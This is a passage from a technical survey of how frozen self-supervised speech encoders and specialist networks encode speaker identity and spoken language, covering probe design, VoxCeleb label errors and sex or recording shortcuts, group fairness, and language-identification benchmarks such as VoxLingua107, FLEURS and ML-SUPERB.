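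In an extreme case, a probe on the last layer of Data2vec Large identified the right speaker only 7.38% of the time, about a tenth of the accuracy of a probe using all the layers. The same layer had the lowest phoneme error rate in the comparison, at 2.58%. This combination is useful for voice conversion, which re-creates a sentence in another person's voice and works better when no information about the original speaker remains. Data2vec's last layer also gave the best conversion results. It still keeps some speaker information, since 7.38% is about 90 times the chance rate.

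Accessibility also depends on how well the probe is trained. With a learning rate of 0.001, wav2vec 2.0 Base reached 75.18% on identification and HuBERT Base reached 70.09%. With a rate of 0.1, HuBERT Base reached 81.42%, while training broke down for wav2vec 2.0. A benchmark with a fixed rate of 0.001 would have ranked wav2vec 2.0 Base higher, although HuBERT Base does better when each model uses the better of its two rates.

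The learned weights α are an unreliable guide to which layers hold the speaker information, although many papers have used them that way. Yang and colleagues trained a separate probe on every second layer of HuBERT Large and wav2vec 2.0 Large. On identification, the rank correlation between a layer's weight and its accuracy was only 0.49, and for both encoders the layer with the largest weight was not the most accurate. One cause is that layers differ in scale. The last layer of these encoders outputs very small numbers, so the weighted-sum probe gives it a huge weight to compensate, even though wav2vec 2.0's last layer is of little use. Scale is not the only cause, because the researchers had already put all layers on the same scale when they measured the correlation of 0.49. They also found that the best single layer sometimes beats the weighted sum, as it did on identification for both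 wav2vec 2.0 Base and HuBERT Base.

Encoders can keep speaker information in their output for the silent parts of a recording. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which identification performance fell by about 30% to 50% on recordings with less than 5% silence. One entry in their challenge therefore added silence to the front of each recording, equal to a tenth of its length, before HuBERT processed it. The verification EER fell from 13.92% to 12.98% for HuBERT Base, but only from 9.81% to 9.61% for HuBERT Large. The added silence contains no voice, so any speaker information in the encoder's output for that silence must have come from the rest of the recording.

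### Changing the probe

Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023), in *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, tested how far SUPERB's rankings depend on its choice of probes. For verification, they first reproduced the x-vector setup on nine frozen encoders, and their scores correlated at 0.97 with those on the SUPERB leaderboard. They then replaced the x-vector network with ECAPA-TDNN, the more recent specialist design, but kept the weighted sum of layers and the VoxCeleb1 data. A third test, with no trained probe, aligned the two recordings in time and compared the encoder's vectors directly, using fixed layer weights that favour the early layers. The table gives the EERs.

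| Encoder | x-vector probe | ECAPA-TDNN probe | No trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM Base+ | 3.74% | 1.76% | 12.87% |
| WavLM Large | 2.98% | 1.77% | 8.73% |
| HuBERT Base | 4.50% | 2.40% | 13.42% |
| Data2vec Large | 4.89% | 2.67% | 10.07% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 5.29% | 2.82% | 13.34% |
| DistilHuBERT | 9.1% | 2.85% | 15.12% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 5.69% | 3.17% | 9.30% |
| Data2vec Base | 5.43% | 3.75% | 14.10% |
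| HuBERT Large | 5.20% | 3.84% | 8.70% |
| Filterbanks | 9.28% | 3.41% | not tested |

With the new probe, the average EER of the nine encoders fell from 5.2% to 2.78%, a relative improvement of 46.5% and the largest for any task in the study. The encoders' ranking also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between the old and new probes. HuBERT Large dropped from fifth place to last, while DistilHuBERT, a compressed version of HuBERT Base, rose from last to sixth. DistilHuBERT with the new probe did slightly better than WavLM Large with the old one, although WavLM Large has 13 times as many parameters.

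Filterbanks gained more from the new probe than the average encoder did, and with it they beat both Data2vec Base and HuBERT Large. The encoders' average lead over filterbanks shrank from about 4.1 points to 0.6. A better probe on filterbanks could therefore provide much of the improvement that had seemed to come from the encoders.

Zaiem and colleagues use these results to argue for larger probes. For speaker verification, however, the probe's design changed more than its size, which grew only from 7.0 to 9.2 million parameters for the Base encoders. They also argue that small probes favour large encoders and so encourage developers to build needlessly big ones. Their results on some other tasks fit this claim, but on verification, HuBERT Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base already outperformed their Large versions with the x-vector probe.

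The encoders' ranking without a trained probe was almost uncorrelated with their ECAPA-TDNN ranking (rank correlation −0.02). HuBERT Large came first without a probe and last with ECAPA-TDNN. Zaiem and colleagues conclude that researchers should drop the probe-free test as a measure of speaker content. That conclusion holds if the aim is to predict how well a full verification system will work. But every Large encoder scores higher than its Base version on the probe-free test, as the Large versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 do on SUPERB's linear identification test. Both tests favor encoders whose speaker information is easy to extract, so Large encoders may make speaker differences more explicit without keeping more of them.

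### Small probes or large ones

The usual argument for a small probe is that it cannot do much by itself. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026), which tries to detect synthetic media from the output of frozen encoders, uses linear probes because they lack the capacity to learn new deep representations. If such a probe succeeds, the structure it relies on must already have been in the encoder's output. Small probes also need little computation. SUPERB's recipes run on a single graphics processor, which matters when a benchmark has 15 tasks. Yang and colleagues accept that their rankings hold only for their particular probes. They say that using several probes per task would be more thorough, but that they did not have the computing resources to do so.

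One argument for a large probe is that it better reflects how people use encoders. Someone building a speaker verification system will put the best network they can on top of the encoder, and an ECAPA-TDNN adds very little computation compared with the encoder itself. Zaiem and colleagues also worry that a popular benchmark may lead developers to abandon an encoder that does badly with the official probe but would have done well with another.

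To check whether the larger probe overfits its training data, Zaiem and colleagues took probes trained on VoxCeleb1 and tested them on CN-Celeb, a dataset of Chinese celebrities, without further training. The ECAPA-TDNN probe still had the lower average EER, with 17.27% against 19.34% on speech and 34.46% against 40.68% on trials that included singing, relative reductions of about 11% and 15%. These averages cover only some of the encoders, but the reductions are much smaller than the 46.5% on VoxCeleb1, so a good part of the improvement probably did not carry over.

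The disagreement is partly about what to measure. SUPERB reports the lowest error found within one family of probes. Zaiem and colleagues would ideally take the lowest error over all families, perhaps with a limit on size, though nobody can compute that. With no limit on the probe or its training data, the comparison would no longer measure the encoders, because by the data-processing inequality the best possible probe would do at least as well on the raw recording. The encoders' shrinking lead over filterbanks is a step toward that result. A small probe is therefore better for finding out what an encoder makes explicit, and a large one is better for choosing an encoder to use in a system. In either case, running filterbanks through the same probe, as both SUPERB and Zaiem and colleagues did, shows how much the encoder adds.

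Some researchers prefer a nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs no training and labels a recording by looking up the most similar labelled recordings. *Audio-JEPA* (2025) argues that this may reflect an encoder's quality better than a linear probe, because an encoder can place similar recordings close together without making the classes linearly separable. The paper's own encoder benefits from this choice, since it came last on roughly half of 20 tasks with the linear probe but first or second on 10 of 16 with nearest neighbours.

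### Which layers carry the speaker

Most studies find that speaker information is easiest to extract from the lower and middle layers. In the 2024 SUPERB analysis, middle layers were best for speaker identification and higher layers for phonemes. *INSPIRE* (2026), a benchmark for finding recordings that fit an instruction, reports a similar pattern for HuBERT Large and WavLM Large, whose retrieval on VCTK, a corpus of many English speakers, was best with lower to middle layers and got worse in later ones. This fits the training of both encoders, which favors learning speech sounds over voices.

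*Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (2026) looked for single directions in the output of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM that correlate with characteristics such as pitch. For most characteristics, correlations were strongest in layers 1 to 10 and weaker in later layers. Pitch in WavLM was an exception, as its correlation rose and fell from layer to layer. The method examines one direction at a time, so the weaker correlations in later layers could mean that the information is spread over many directions rather than lost. WavLM had the highest correlations overall, which fits its lead on SUPERB.

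*A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2025) found that speaker information unexpectedly recovers in the final layers of some models. In Data2vec Large, by contrast, speaker information is very hard to extract from the final layers. The best layer in one encoder may therefore not be the best in another.

All of these methods only read the encoder's output. *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2025) instead changed the network. It identified neurons associated with i-vectors and with clusters of similar speech features, then pruned the feed-forward layers while protecting those neurons. Protecting them preserved significantly more speaker information. This is stronger evidence that the neurons help carry the speaker's identity than a correlation would be, because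 the experiment intervened in the network.

### Encoder tests in 2025 and 2026

*Quieter Than the Room* (2026) reran SUPERB's speaker verification task to measure how interfering sounds, such as church bells and breaking glass, affect frozen encoders. It deliberately kept the training of the verification probes short, and its EERs on clean speech were within about one point of the published ones. That is close enough to compare each encoder with and without interference. But HuBERT Base and HuBERT Large differ by less than one point, so the same setup could not settle which of those two is better.

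WavLM no longer holds the record on SUPERB. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAR*, report better results than WavLM Large on 12 of the benchmark's 15 tasks. SPEAR learns by predicting fine-grained codes that represent the output of two existing encoders, one for speech and one for general sound. Like WavLM, it is sometimes trained on two recordings mixed together, but it has to predict codes from both, in proportion to their power, instead of ignoring one. This trains the encoder to keep information about every source, which should help when several people are speaking in a room.

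*X-ARES* (Zhang, Dinkel and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark, with 22 tasks in speech, environmental sound and music, including identification of VoxCeleb1's 1,251 speakers. Unlike SUPERB, it takes a single sequence of vectors from each encoder, so whoever submits the encoder has to choose the layer. It scores most tasks with both a linear probe and nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, HuBERT averages 0.602 over the tasks with the linear probe and 0.207 with nearest neighbours, while WavLM averages 0.525 and 0.437. HuBERT therefore depends much more than WavLM on a trained linear layer. These averages are not speaker scores, since they include music and environmental sounds, and some tasks have no nearest-neighbour version.

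Zhang and colleagues single out two general audio encoders, Dasheng and ATST-Frame, among the encoders that excel at speaker identification. Evidently, an encoder does not need to be pretrained on speech alone to score well. However, a general audio encoder may also preserve more information about the room and the microphone, which could raise the score by letting a classifier identify speakers from recording conditions instead of their voices.

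Papers on newer encoders, such as *JASPER* (2026), report results on X-ARES and on a linear protocol modelled on SUPERB. *JASPER* and *BEST-RQ-2* (2026) also test the frozen encoder by feeding its output to an audio language model. The language model then serves as the probe, so a low score could come from the encoder, the language model or the connection between them.

Developers who only want low error rates usually also fine-tune the encoder, so the score no longer describes the pretrained model. *Rethinking Leveraging Pre-Trained Multi-Layer Representations for Speaker Verification* (2025) fine-tunes WavLM and replaces the weighted average of layers with a different way of combining them. On a list of hard VoxCeleb1 trials, its EER was 14% to 40% lower in relative terms than that of a weighted-average method of similar size. The weighted average, which SUPERB also uses, may therefore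 lose some of the information in the layers.

On VoxCeleb1's original trial list, a complete system in *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) that combines WavLM with ECAPA-TDNN has an EER of 0.973%. ECAPA-TDNN does about as well there without a foundation model, so this list can no longer show much benefit from pretraining. Harder conditions still leave plenty of room for improvement. The EER is 2.243% on the hard trial list, and when *Beyond Short Segments* shortened the recordings, its standard system's EER rose from 2.393% at three seconds to 18.437% at one second.

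Self-supervised training can also target speaker information directly. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) compares methods that train a speaker-embedding network without speaker labels. The best of them, DINO, had an EER of 2.82% on the original list with an ECAPA-TDNN, compared with 1.34% for the same network trained with labels. The error rate was about twice as high without labels, but the network still produced usable speaker embeddings.

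General encoders had much higher error rates than specialist speaker networks in *InterBias-SV*, which averaged results over 17 experiments with varied and often difficult conditions. Among the specialists, ECAPA-TDNN had an average EER of 10.1% and the older x-vector network 18.1%, while WavLM Large had 33.1% and HuBERT Large 41.5%. Even UniSpeech-SAT, whose pretraining included a speaker-aware objective, had 38.0%. The specialists' scores show that difficult trials alone don't explain these error rates. The most likely explanation is that the general encoders had no trained speaker network on top, whereas WavLM Large had one when it reached 3.77% on SUPERB. The choice of layers may also matter, since Zaiem and colleagues got an EER of 8.70% from HuBERT Large on VoxCeleb1 without a trained probe by giving more weight to the early layers.

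## Separating the voice from sex, recording conditions and speaking style

Most of the speaker scores so far come from VoxCeleb. A low error rate there means less if the test pairs let a model rely on shortcuts, such as differences in sex, room or microphone.

### VoxCeleb and its labels

In *VoxCeleb*, Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman (2017) built the first version, VoxCeleb1, without human annotators. They started with 2,622 names of actors, athletes, entrepreneurs and other well-known people, and downloaded the top 50 YouTube results for each name plus the word "interview". Software tracked the faces in each video, compared lip movements with the sound to identify the speaker, and checked whether the speaker's face was the celebrity's. The last two steps used strict thresholds. On benchmark data, these let through no false matches but missed 39% and 27% of the true ones, respectively. This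 left 153,516 clips of 1,251 people, averaging 8.2 seconds each. In *VoxCeleb2*, Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman (2018) repeated the process with newer software and looser thresholds, and collected 1.1 million clips of 6,112 people. Specialist networks are commonly trained on VoxCeleb2 and tested on VoxCeleb1.

A VoxCeleb label therefore depends on whose face was on screen, not on how the voice sounded. This keeps the labels independent of existing speaker verification models, unlike the cleaned Common Voice labels in *TidyVoice*. But Hutiri and Ding (2022) point out in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* that people drop out of the data when face recognition fails on them.

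Some speaker labels are wrong. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (Huh, Chung and colleagues, 2024) reviews a contest held every year from 2019 to 2023. Its organisers collected test clips of other celebrities in the same way and checked them by hand. The first- and second-placed systems of 2022 and 2023 all misjudged the same 232 of 208,008 test pairs. Sixteen of these were labelled as the same speaker, but 12 of those labels were wrong. Eight of the mislabelled pairs were siblings, because a video's title named only the famous one, and four were people who share a name. The other 216 pairs were correctly labelled as different speakers, and in each pair both speakers were of the same sex.

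Huh and colleagues consider the 12 errors insignificant, at 0.006% of all pairs. However, only about 4% of the pairs are target trials, so the errors affect about 0.14% of those, which is not negligible when the best system has an EER of 0.47%. The check also cannot find a wrong label that the systems reproduce, as could happen when two siblings sound enough alike to pass as one person.

Nobody checked the much larger training set, VoxCeleb2, as closely. *Simple Attention Module based Speaker Verification with Iterative noisy label detection* (2021) shows clips from it that have different faces under one speaker's name, and proposes finding mislabeled clips by comparing each one with the other videos under the same name.

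### What a sex detector would score

The original VoxCeleb1 trial list, Vox1-O, covers the 40 people whose names start with E. *Fairness and Privacy in Voice Biometrics* (2023) counts 25 men and 15 women among them. Chung and colleagues worried that developers would tune their systems to so few speakers, so they added two longer lists. Vox1-E pairs clips drawn at random from all of VoxCeleb1, while Vox1-H pairs only clips from people of the same sex and nationality. The table gives the EERs of Chung and colleagues' best network, a ResNet-50.

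| List | Speakers | Pairs | Non-target pairs | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vox1-O | 40 | about 37,600 | any two people | 3.95% |
| Vox1-E | 1,251 | 581,480 | any two people | 4.42% |
| Vox1-H | 1,190 | 552,536 | same sex and nationality | 7.33% |

The effect of matching can be illustrated with a hypothetical program that detects a speaker's sex perfectly and nothing else. It is tested on 1,000 target pairs and 1,000 non-target pairs, and half of the non-target pairs combine a man with a woman. If the program answers "same speaker" whenever the sexes match, it gets all the targets and 500 of the non-targets right, for an accuracy of 75%.

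At this setting it misses no targets and accepts 50% of non-targets. To make the two error rates equal, it has to reject some same-sex pairs at random. If it accepts a share q of all same-sex pairs, it misses 1 − q of the targets and accepts q/2 of the non-targets. These rates are equal when q is two-thirds, so the EER is 33.3%.

Now replace the 500 mixed pairs with same-sex ones. The program can no longer distinguish any pair from any other.

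| Measure | Half of non-targets mixed | No mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% |
| EER | 33.3% | 50% |
| minDCF at 1% targets | 1 | 1 |

The minDCF gives the program no credit on either list, because accepting half of the impostors has a normalised cost of 49.5.

The first column is close to the actual mix of trials in Vox1-O and Vox1-E. Two different speakers drawn at random from the 25 men and 15 women in Vox1-O are of opposite sexes 48% of the time, and two drawn from all of VoxCeleb1, which has 690 men, are of opposite sexes 49.5% of the time. A perfect sex detector would therefore have an EER of about 34% on either list, lower than that of several audio language models that Thebaud and colleagues tested.

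A higher error rate on Vox1-H does not by itself show that a system relies on sex. If a system never confuses a man with a woman, removing the mixed-sex pairs doubles its false acceptance rate at the same threshold, because those pairs were half of the non-targets and caused no errors. If nothing else changes, its new EER must lie between the old one and twice the old one. The ResNet-50's EER rose by a factor of 1.7 from Vox1-E to Vox1-H. In *SpeakerCard-1M* (Peng, Plchot and colleagues, 2026), ECAPA-TDNN's rose by a factor of 1.9, from 0.99% to 1.87%. Both increases are within that range. The EER on Vox1-H matters more than the increase. An EER near 50% would suggest that a system detects little besides sex, and ECAPA-TDNN's 1.87% is low enough to make it unlikely that it detects only sex.

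The speakers in a Vox1-H pair can still differ in other ways, such as age and accent. *SVEva Fair* (2021) notes that 67% of the list consists of US nationals, who can have very different accents. The nationality labels are also only a rough guide to accent, because they come from citizenship as given on Wikipedia.

### Clips from the same video

Two clips from one video share a room, a microphone and a day. In VoxCeleb's training data, they also almost always have the same speaker label, and Huh and colleagues warn that a network could use the background as a shortcut. For identification, Nagrani and colleagues partly guarded against this by reserving one whole video of each person for testing. A probe is therefore tested on videos it has not trained on, although a talk-show host's training and test videos may all come from the same studio.

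The verification lists are less strict. *Design Guidelines for Inclusive Speaker Verification Evaluation Datasets* finds that in about 12% of the target pairs in Vox1-H, both clips come from the same recording, and it compares this list with a new one that excludes such pairs. At a false acceptance rate of 1%, the same network missed 5% of targets on Vox1-H and 15% on the new list. The paper attributes the increase to harder target pairs, but excluding same-recording pairs can explain only a small part of it. Even if the network had never missed a same-recording pair, its miss rate on the remaining 88% would have been 5.7%. Most of the increase must come from other changes, such as the new list's different non-target pairs and its equal weighting of speakers.

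The 2022 challenge offers a better test because it varied the target and non-target pairs separately. The hard non-target pairs were clips of two people speaking in the same video, and the hard target pairs were clips of one person at clearly different ages, as estimated from the face. The table gives EERs for a baseline network and the winning network, both trained only on VoxCeleb2.

| Target pairs | Non-target pairs | Baseline | Winner |
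|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 1.47% | 0.90% |
| Ordinary | Same video | 3.25% | 1.35% |
| Large age gap | Ordinary | 4.50% | 1.33% |
| Large age gap | Same video | 9.27% | 2.07% |

If the two difficulties added up, the baseline's EER in the last row would be 6.28%. It is much higher, probably because a shared room makes strangers seem more alike while the years between one person's clips make them seem less alike. The winner handles both difficulties much better with the same training data, so training on VoxCeleb's labels does not have to make a network depend this heavily on the background.

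Other differences between the recordings may affect the comparison. The same-video clips came from another collection and could be as short as 1.5 seconds, whereas VoxCeleb1 clips last at least four seconds. Recordings made many years apart usually also differ in equipment, so the large-age-gap pairs do not isolate the effect of ageing.

### Devices, distance, genre and length

The Chinese dataset CN-Celeb has more than 600,000 clips of 3,000 people in 11 genres. The challenge organisers used part of it to test how well systems adapt to new material, leaving out singing, plays, films, advertisements and drama. A baseline trained on VoxCeleb2 had an EER of 16.88% on this easier subset in 2022, compared with 1.29% on the 2019 celebrity test. Further training on 1,000 labelled CN-Celeb clips from 50 people reduced it to 13.93%, and the winning entry, which also used about 455,000 unlabelled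 clips, reached 7.03%. The two tests differ in language, genre and recording conditions, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to any one of these.

In *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied one condition at a time. They drew equal numbers of target and non-target pairs from VoxCeleb1, CN-Celeb and 3D-Speaker, a dataset designed to vary device, distance and dialect. For example, each target pair in the age test consisted of recordings of one person made more than ten years apart, and each non-target pair in the sex test came from two people of the same sex. The table shows the accuracy of ECAPA-TDNN, their reference model.

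| Condition | Dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | VoxCeleb1 | 99.33% |
| Age | VoxCeleb1 | 94.13% |
| Device | 3D-Speaker | 94.67% |
| Dialect | 3D-Speaker | 93.00% |
| Distance | 3D-Speaker | 88.27% |
| Same scene | CN-Celeb | 93.50% |
| Different scenes | CN-Celeb | 80.10% |
| Under 2 seconds | CN-Celeb | 78.80% |
| 2 to 6 seconds | CN-Celeb | 91.10% |
| Over 6 seconds | CN-Celeb | 95.60% |

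Distance was harder than a change of device, perhaps because a distant microphone picks up more of the room. A change of scene worsened results by more than 13 points. Some of these losses may come from a badly placed threshold.

Clip length affects accuracy even on familiar material. The 2023 winner with unrestricted training data had an EER of 0.47% on the 2019 celebrity test, and 0.03% on the pairs where both clips were longer than eight seconds. A longer clip contains more vowels, pitches and pauses, so it is a better sample of how someone talks.

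### Acting and emotion

The 2020 challenge added film scenes, in which actors disguise their voices and show more emotion than in interviews. Some trials paired a film clip with an interview with the same actor. The winner's EER was 3.73% on that year's full test, compared with 0.83% on the 2019 test.

Kamel and colleagues tested emotion with RAVDESS, a collection of acted emotional speech. The average EER over 12 encoders was 8.3% when both recordings were neutral, 19.1% when both were fearful, and 25.6% when one was neutral and the other fearful. So fear made voices harder to match even when it was present in both recordings. For every emotion they compared with neutral speech, including fear, pairing an emotional recording with a neutral one gave more errors than pairing two recordings with the same emotion.

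Those averages exaggerate the problem for speaker-trained networks, because five of the 12 encoders had no speaker training. In a related experiment that combined emotions with background noise, the average EER, calculated from the published figures, was about 5% for the seven speaker-trained networks and 39% for the other five. Speakers should be harder to recognize when they whisper than when they express most emotions, because the vocal folds stop vibrating and the voice loses its pitch.

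### Specialists outside their training data

In *TidyVoice*, a ResNet-293 has the best results on the three VoxCeleb lists. This very deep specialist network, trained on YouTube speech from over 117,000 people, has an EER of 0.30% on Vox1-O, 0.57% on Vox1-E and 1.02% on Vox1-H. Its EER rises to 2.97% on CANDOR, a set of online conversations in English between about 190 people, and to 2.74% on sentences that volunteers read aloud for Common Voice. The Common Voice figure may be too low, because a similar ResNet-293 was used to clean the data.

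An average can also hide very poor results for individual languages. Before training on read speech, the EER was 29.51% for Odia, a language of eastern India, and 26.67% for Czech. Training on read speech reduced these to 0.87% and 1.57%, though some languages had very few test pairs.

The same paper trained a smaller ResNet-34 from scratch, using only read speech from more than 141,000 speakers. Its EER was 0.39% on new speakers reading aloud, about as low as the best YouTube-trained networks achieve on Vox1-O, but 11.14% on Vox1-O itself. A volunteer may well record every sentence at home on one phone, so the network could have reached 0.39% partly by recognising phones and rooms. It may also have learned features of the voice that hold only when people read aloud. Either way, having so many speakers did not make up for the lack of variety in each speaker's recordings.

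Training on more varied speech improved speaker verification on conversation. Further training on the read speech lowered the YouTube-trained ResNet-293's EER on CANDOR from 2.97% to 1.60%, even though CANDOR contains no reading. It also raised the model's EER on Vox1-O from 0.30% to 0.53%, so anyone choosing between the two versions by Vox1-O alone would have picked the one that does worse on ordinary conversation.

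### Differences between groups

Hutiri and Ding tested two baseline networks from the VoxCeleb challenge on all three VoxCeleb1 lists. They used a single threshold for all speakers, chosen to minimize the overall detection cost assuming 5% of trials were targets, and compared each group's cost with the overall cost. On Vox1-H, the larger network had above-average costs for women of every nationality except American. US men had error rates close to the average, while Indian women had 13 times the average false acceptance rate and 1.3 times the average miss rate.

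If the threshold had only been too low for Indian women, they would have had more false acceptances but fewer misses. Both rates were above average, so the network must also have been worse at telling these women apart. The exact factor of 13 is less certain, because Vox1-H includes only 26 Indian speakers, men and women combined, and one or two similar voices could account for many of the false acceptances.

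The gap in error rates between men and women, measured in percentage points, is much smaller in newer systems. On the 2019 celebrity test, the 2023 winner with unrestricted data had an EER of 0.43% on 85,738 pairs of men and 0.59% on 78,750 pairs of women. The women's error rate is still 37% higher, and the gap could be larger with one threshold for everyone.

Huh and colleagues suspect that systems do worse on women because 61% of the speakers in the training data are men. This is consistent with a 2013 evaluation on mobile recordings, where the training set had two men for every woman and all 12 systems did worse on women, with error rates 49% higher on average. But a group's share of the training data cannot be the whole explanation. English is the most common language in VoxCeleb2, yet neither the baseline nor the two best systems of 2021 had their lowest error rate on English pairs.

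### Human listeners

Huh and colleagues describe recent models as easily "super-human" because people are poor at recognising unfamiliar voices. They cite earlier research for this but give no human error rate on VoxCeleb pairs, so the size of the models' advantage is unknown. A fair comparison would give listeners the same short clips, with speakers matched for sex and nationality. It would also exclude celebrities the listeners know, because someone who has watched an actor for years has heard far more of that voice than one eight-second sample.

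### What "stable" can mean

Nagrani and colleagues note that one person's voice varies with age, accent, emotion, intonation and manner of speaking, among other things. Peng and colleagues try to separate lasting traits (sex, age, pitch range, timbre, accent and language) from temporary states (emotion, speaking rate, recording channel and surroundings). But some of the traits also change, since speakers age and their pitch can rise when they are frightened. Automatic labels add further inconsistency. For 4.52% of speakers, the sex classifier's overall label contradicted more than a fifth of the labels for their individual clips.

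*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues against treating a voice as unique like a fingerprint. An embedding comes from a limited and perhaps atypical sample of how someone speaks. Earlier probing experiments found that x-vectors contained traces of the words, the channel and the length of the recording, but still worked well for verification. ECAPA-TDNN similarity scores also vary systematically with the age difference between the two recordings.

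A voice can still be stable in a weaker sense if, over a given range of moods, states of health and years, one person's recordings remain more similar to each other than to recordings of the people who sound most like them. Any claim of stability must specify that range. With the best specialist models, celebrity interviews come close to meeting this standard, even in same-sex pairs, but clips under two seconds do not. There is little evidence about illness. InterBias-SV includes people with speech disorders, but its reference speakers come from another corpus, so it cannot show how a disorder affects recognition. Nor would it show how a cold affects recognition of the same person.

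For some uses, a voice only needs to be stable for a short time. A bank, for example, could update its stored sample after every successful call, so the voice would only have to stay recognisable until the next one. But if the bank accepted the wrong caller or a cloned voice, that voice would become part of the sample.

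## Identifying the spoken language

Language identification depends on what the speakers of a language share and other people lack, whereas speaker verification depends on what distinguishes one voice from others. Differences in rooms and microphones also confound language identification, because the recordings of a language often come from a single website, collection project or small group of people.

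### What gives a language away

The most direct cue to a language is its set of sounds. Fernandes and Choudhary list such cues for the languages of India. Sindhi has implosives (consonants made with the air drawn inwards), Punjabi uses tone to tell words apart, and Tamil distinguishes long vowels from short ones while Bengali does not. The permitted order of sounds also helps. No English word starts with the "ng" of "sing", but many Vietnamese words do. Rhythm is a weaker cue because it can vary within a language, as it does between Indian and British English. Words are the clearest evidence, provided the clip contains enough of them and the model can recognise them.

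A system that identifies spoken languages cannot use spelling. Hindi and Urdu, for example, have different scripts but share an everyday spoken form, so casual conversation contains few cues for telling them apart. Many of the sounds that distinguish languages are also rare, and a one-second clip may contain none of them.

### From sound sequences to pooled vectors

Older phonotactic systems relied on the order of sounds. As Alumäe and Fedorchenko (2025) explain in *TalTech Systems for the Interspeech 2025 ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge*, such a system first converts speech into a sequence of sound units u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. It then calculates how probable that sequence is in each language, using statistics from transcribed speech. If the statistics cover pairs of neighbouring sounds, the score for language L is

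log P(u₁ | L) + log P(u₂ | u₁, L) + … + log P(uₙ | uₙ₋₁, L)

and the system picks the language with the highest score. Evidence builds up quickly with length. If each pair is on average 1.5 times as probable in one language as in another, ten pairs favour the first by a factor of about 58, and forty pairs by a factor of about 11 million.

Current systems mostly run the recording through a pretrained speech encoder, pool the vectors into one, and classify the result, without explicitly modeling the sequence of sounds. Pooling discards the order of the vectors, but each vector depends on the sounds around it, so some information about order can survive. The pooled vector can also contain information about the voice, the room and the microphone, most of which a phonotactic system discards when it reduces speech to symbols.

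### What each test set controls

NIST's language evaluations use mostly telephone conversations and focus on hard distinctions, such as those between Arabic dialects. They have never aimed at wide coverage. Valk and Alumäe (2020), in *VoxLingua107*, add that the data are expensive, because the standard training recipe for the 2007 evaluation needed collections that cost outsiders $15,400.

Their free alternative covers 107 languages with 6,628 hours of YouTube speech. They searched YouTube for three-word phrases from each language's Wikipedia and kept videos whose titles and descriptions were in that language. Volunteers found that about 85% of the clips contained speech in the expected language, 6% were in another language and most of the rest had no speech. A filter built on a language identifier then cut the share of wrong labels to 2%.

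The VoxLingua107 test set has 1,609 clips in 33 languages, each confirmed by at least two volunteers. It comes from the filtered data, so it lacks the roughly one in ten correctly labelled clips that the filter rejected, and those were presumably among the hardest. Valk and Alumäe also kept clips from any one video out of both training and test, but they could not do the same for channels. A model may therefore recognise a YouTuber from training and give that person's usual language. (The TidyLang Challenge counters this cue with people who speak several languages.)

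*FLEURS* (Conneau, Ma and colleagues, 2022) recorded native speakers of 102 languages reading translations of the same 2,009 sentences from English Wikipedia, aiming for three readers per sentence. Because the sentences are shared, a model cannot identify the language from the topic. No test speaker appears in the training data, but Conneau and colleagues still warn against models that learn the training speakers instead of the languages. Their better baseline had an accuracy of 73.3%, ranging from 51.7% for South Asian languages to 87.8% for a group of four East Asian languages.

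ML-SUPERB (Shi, Berrebbi and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 languages and tests frozen encoders with a small transformer as the probe. The probe trains on ten minutes or one hour of speech from each language-corpus pair. The table gives LID accuracy, which excludes 20 languages for which the probe gets only five clips each.

| Input to the probe | Pretraining languages | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
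| Filterbanks | none | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | English | 54.4% | 80.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | English | 30.9% | 8.0% |
| HuBERT Base | English | 61.2% | 86.1% |
| XLSR-53 | 53 | 6.6% | 87.1% |
| XLSR-128 | 128 | 66.9% | 87.9% |

The accuracy of wav2vec 2.0 Large dropped sharply to 8.0% with more training speech. The probe must have caused the drop, since the encoder was frozen. The same encoder reached 78.2% when the probe was also trained to transcribe.

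HuBERT Base comes within two points of XLSR-128 although it was pretrained only on English. It may represent sounds in enough detail to separate languages that were not in its pretraining data. But training and test clips come from the same corpora, and some languages, such as endangered ones from Mexico, have collections of their own. A probe could identify those languages by recognising the collection, as with the Ethiopian broadcasts in NIST's 2022 test.

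*Findings of the 2023 ML-SUPERB Challenge* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark to 154 languages and added a hidden set that includes conversation and singing. With an hour of training speech, XLSR-128 scored 70.2% on the hidden set and 87.9% on the public set. The probes were also trained on the new material, so the lower score reflects harder recordings and different languages, and provides little evidence about transfer.

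### MMS-LID and its variants

In *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues (2023) pretrained the MMS encoders on 1,406 languages and built language identifiers on top of them. *Acoustic Domain Shift in Spoken Language Identification* (Derrida, Duroselle and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as the encoder, an average over time, and a classification layer. Different versions cover 126, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,017 languages. The smallest was trained on labelled speech from FLEURS and VoxLingua107, while the project's wide coverage depends heavily on recorded readings of religious texts. If a language has only one such recording, its label coincides with a particular set of readers and a particular studio.

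Accuracy on the major languages falls only slightly as the list of languages grows. On ten major Indian languages, Fernandes and Choudhary measured a macro-F1 of 0.826 for the 126-language version, 0.816 for 256, 0.812 for 2,048 and 0.807 for 4,017. Smaller languages are much harder to identify. Their wider test had 23 varieties, made up of India's 22 official "scheduled" languages and Indian English. The 4,017-language version covers 21 of these, but its macro-F1 on those 21 was only 0.467.

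### The ML-SUPERB 2.0 challenge of 2025

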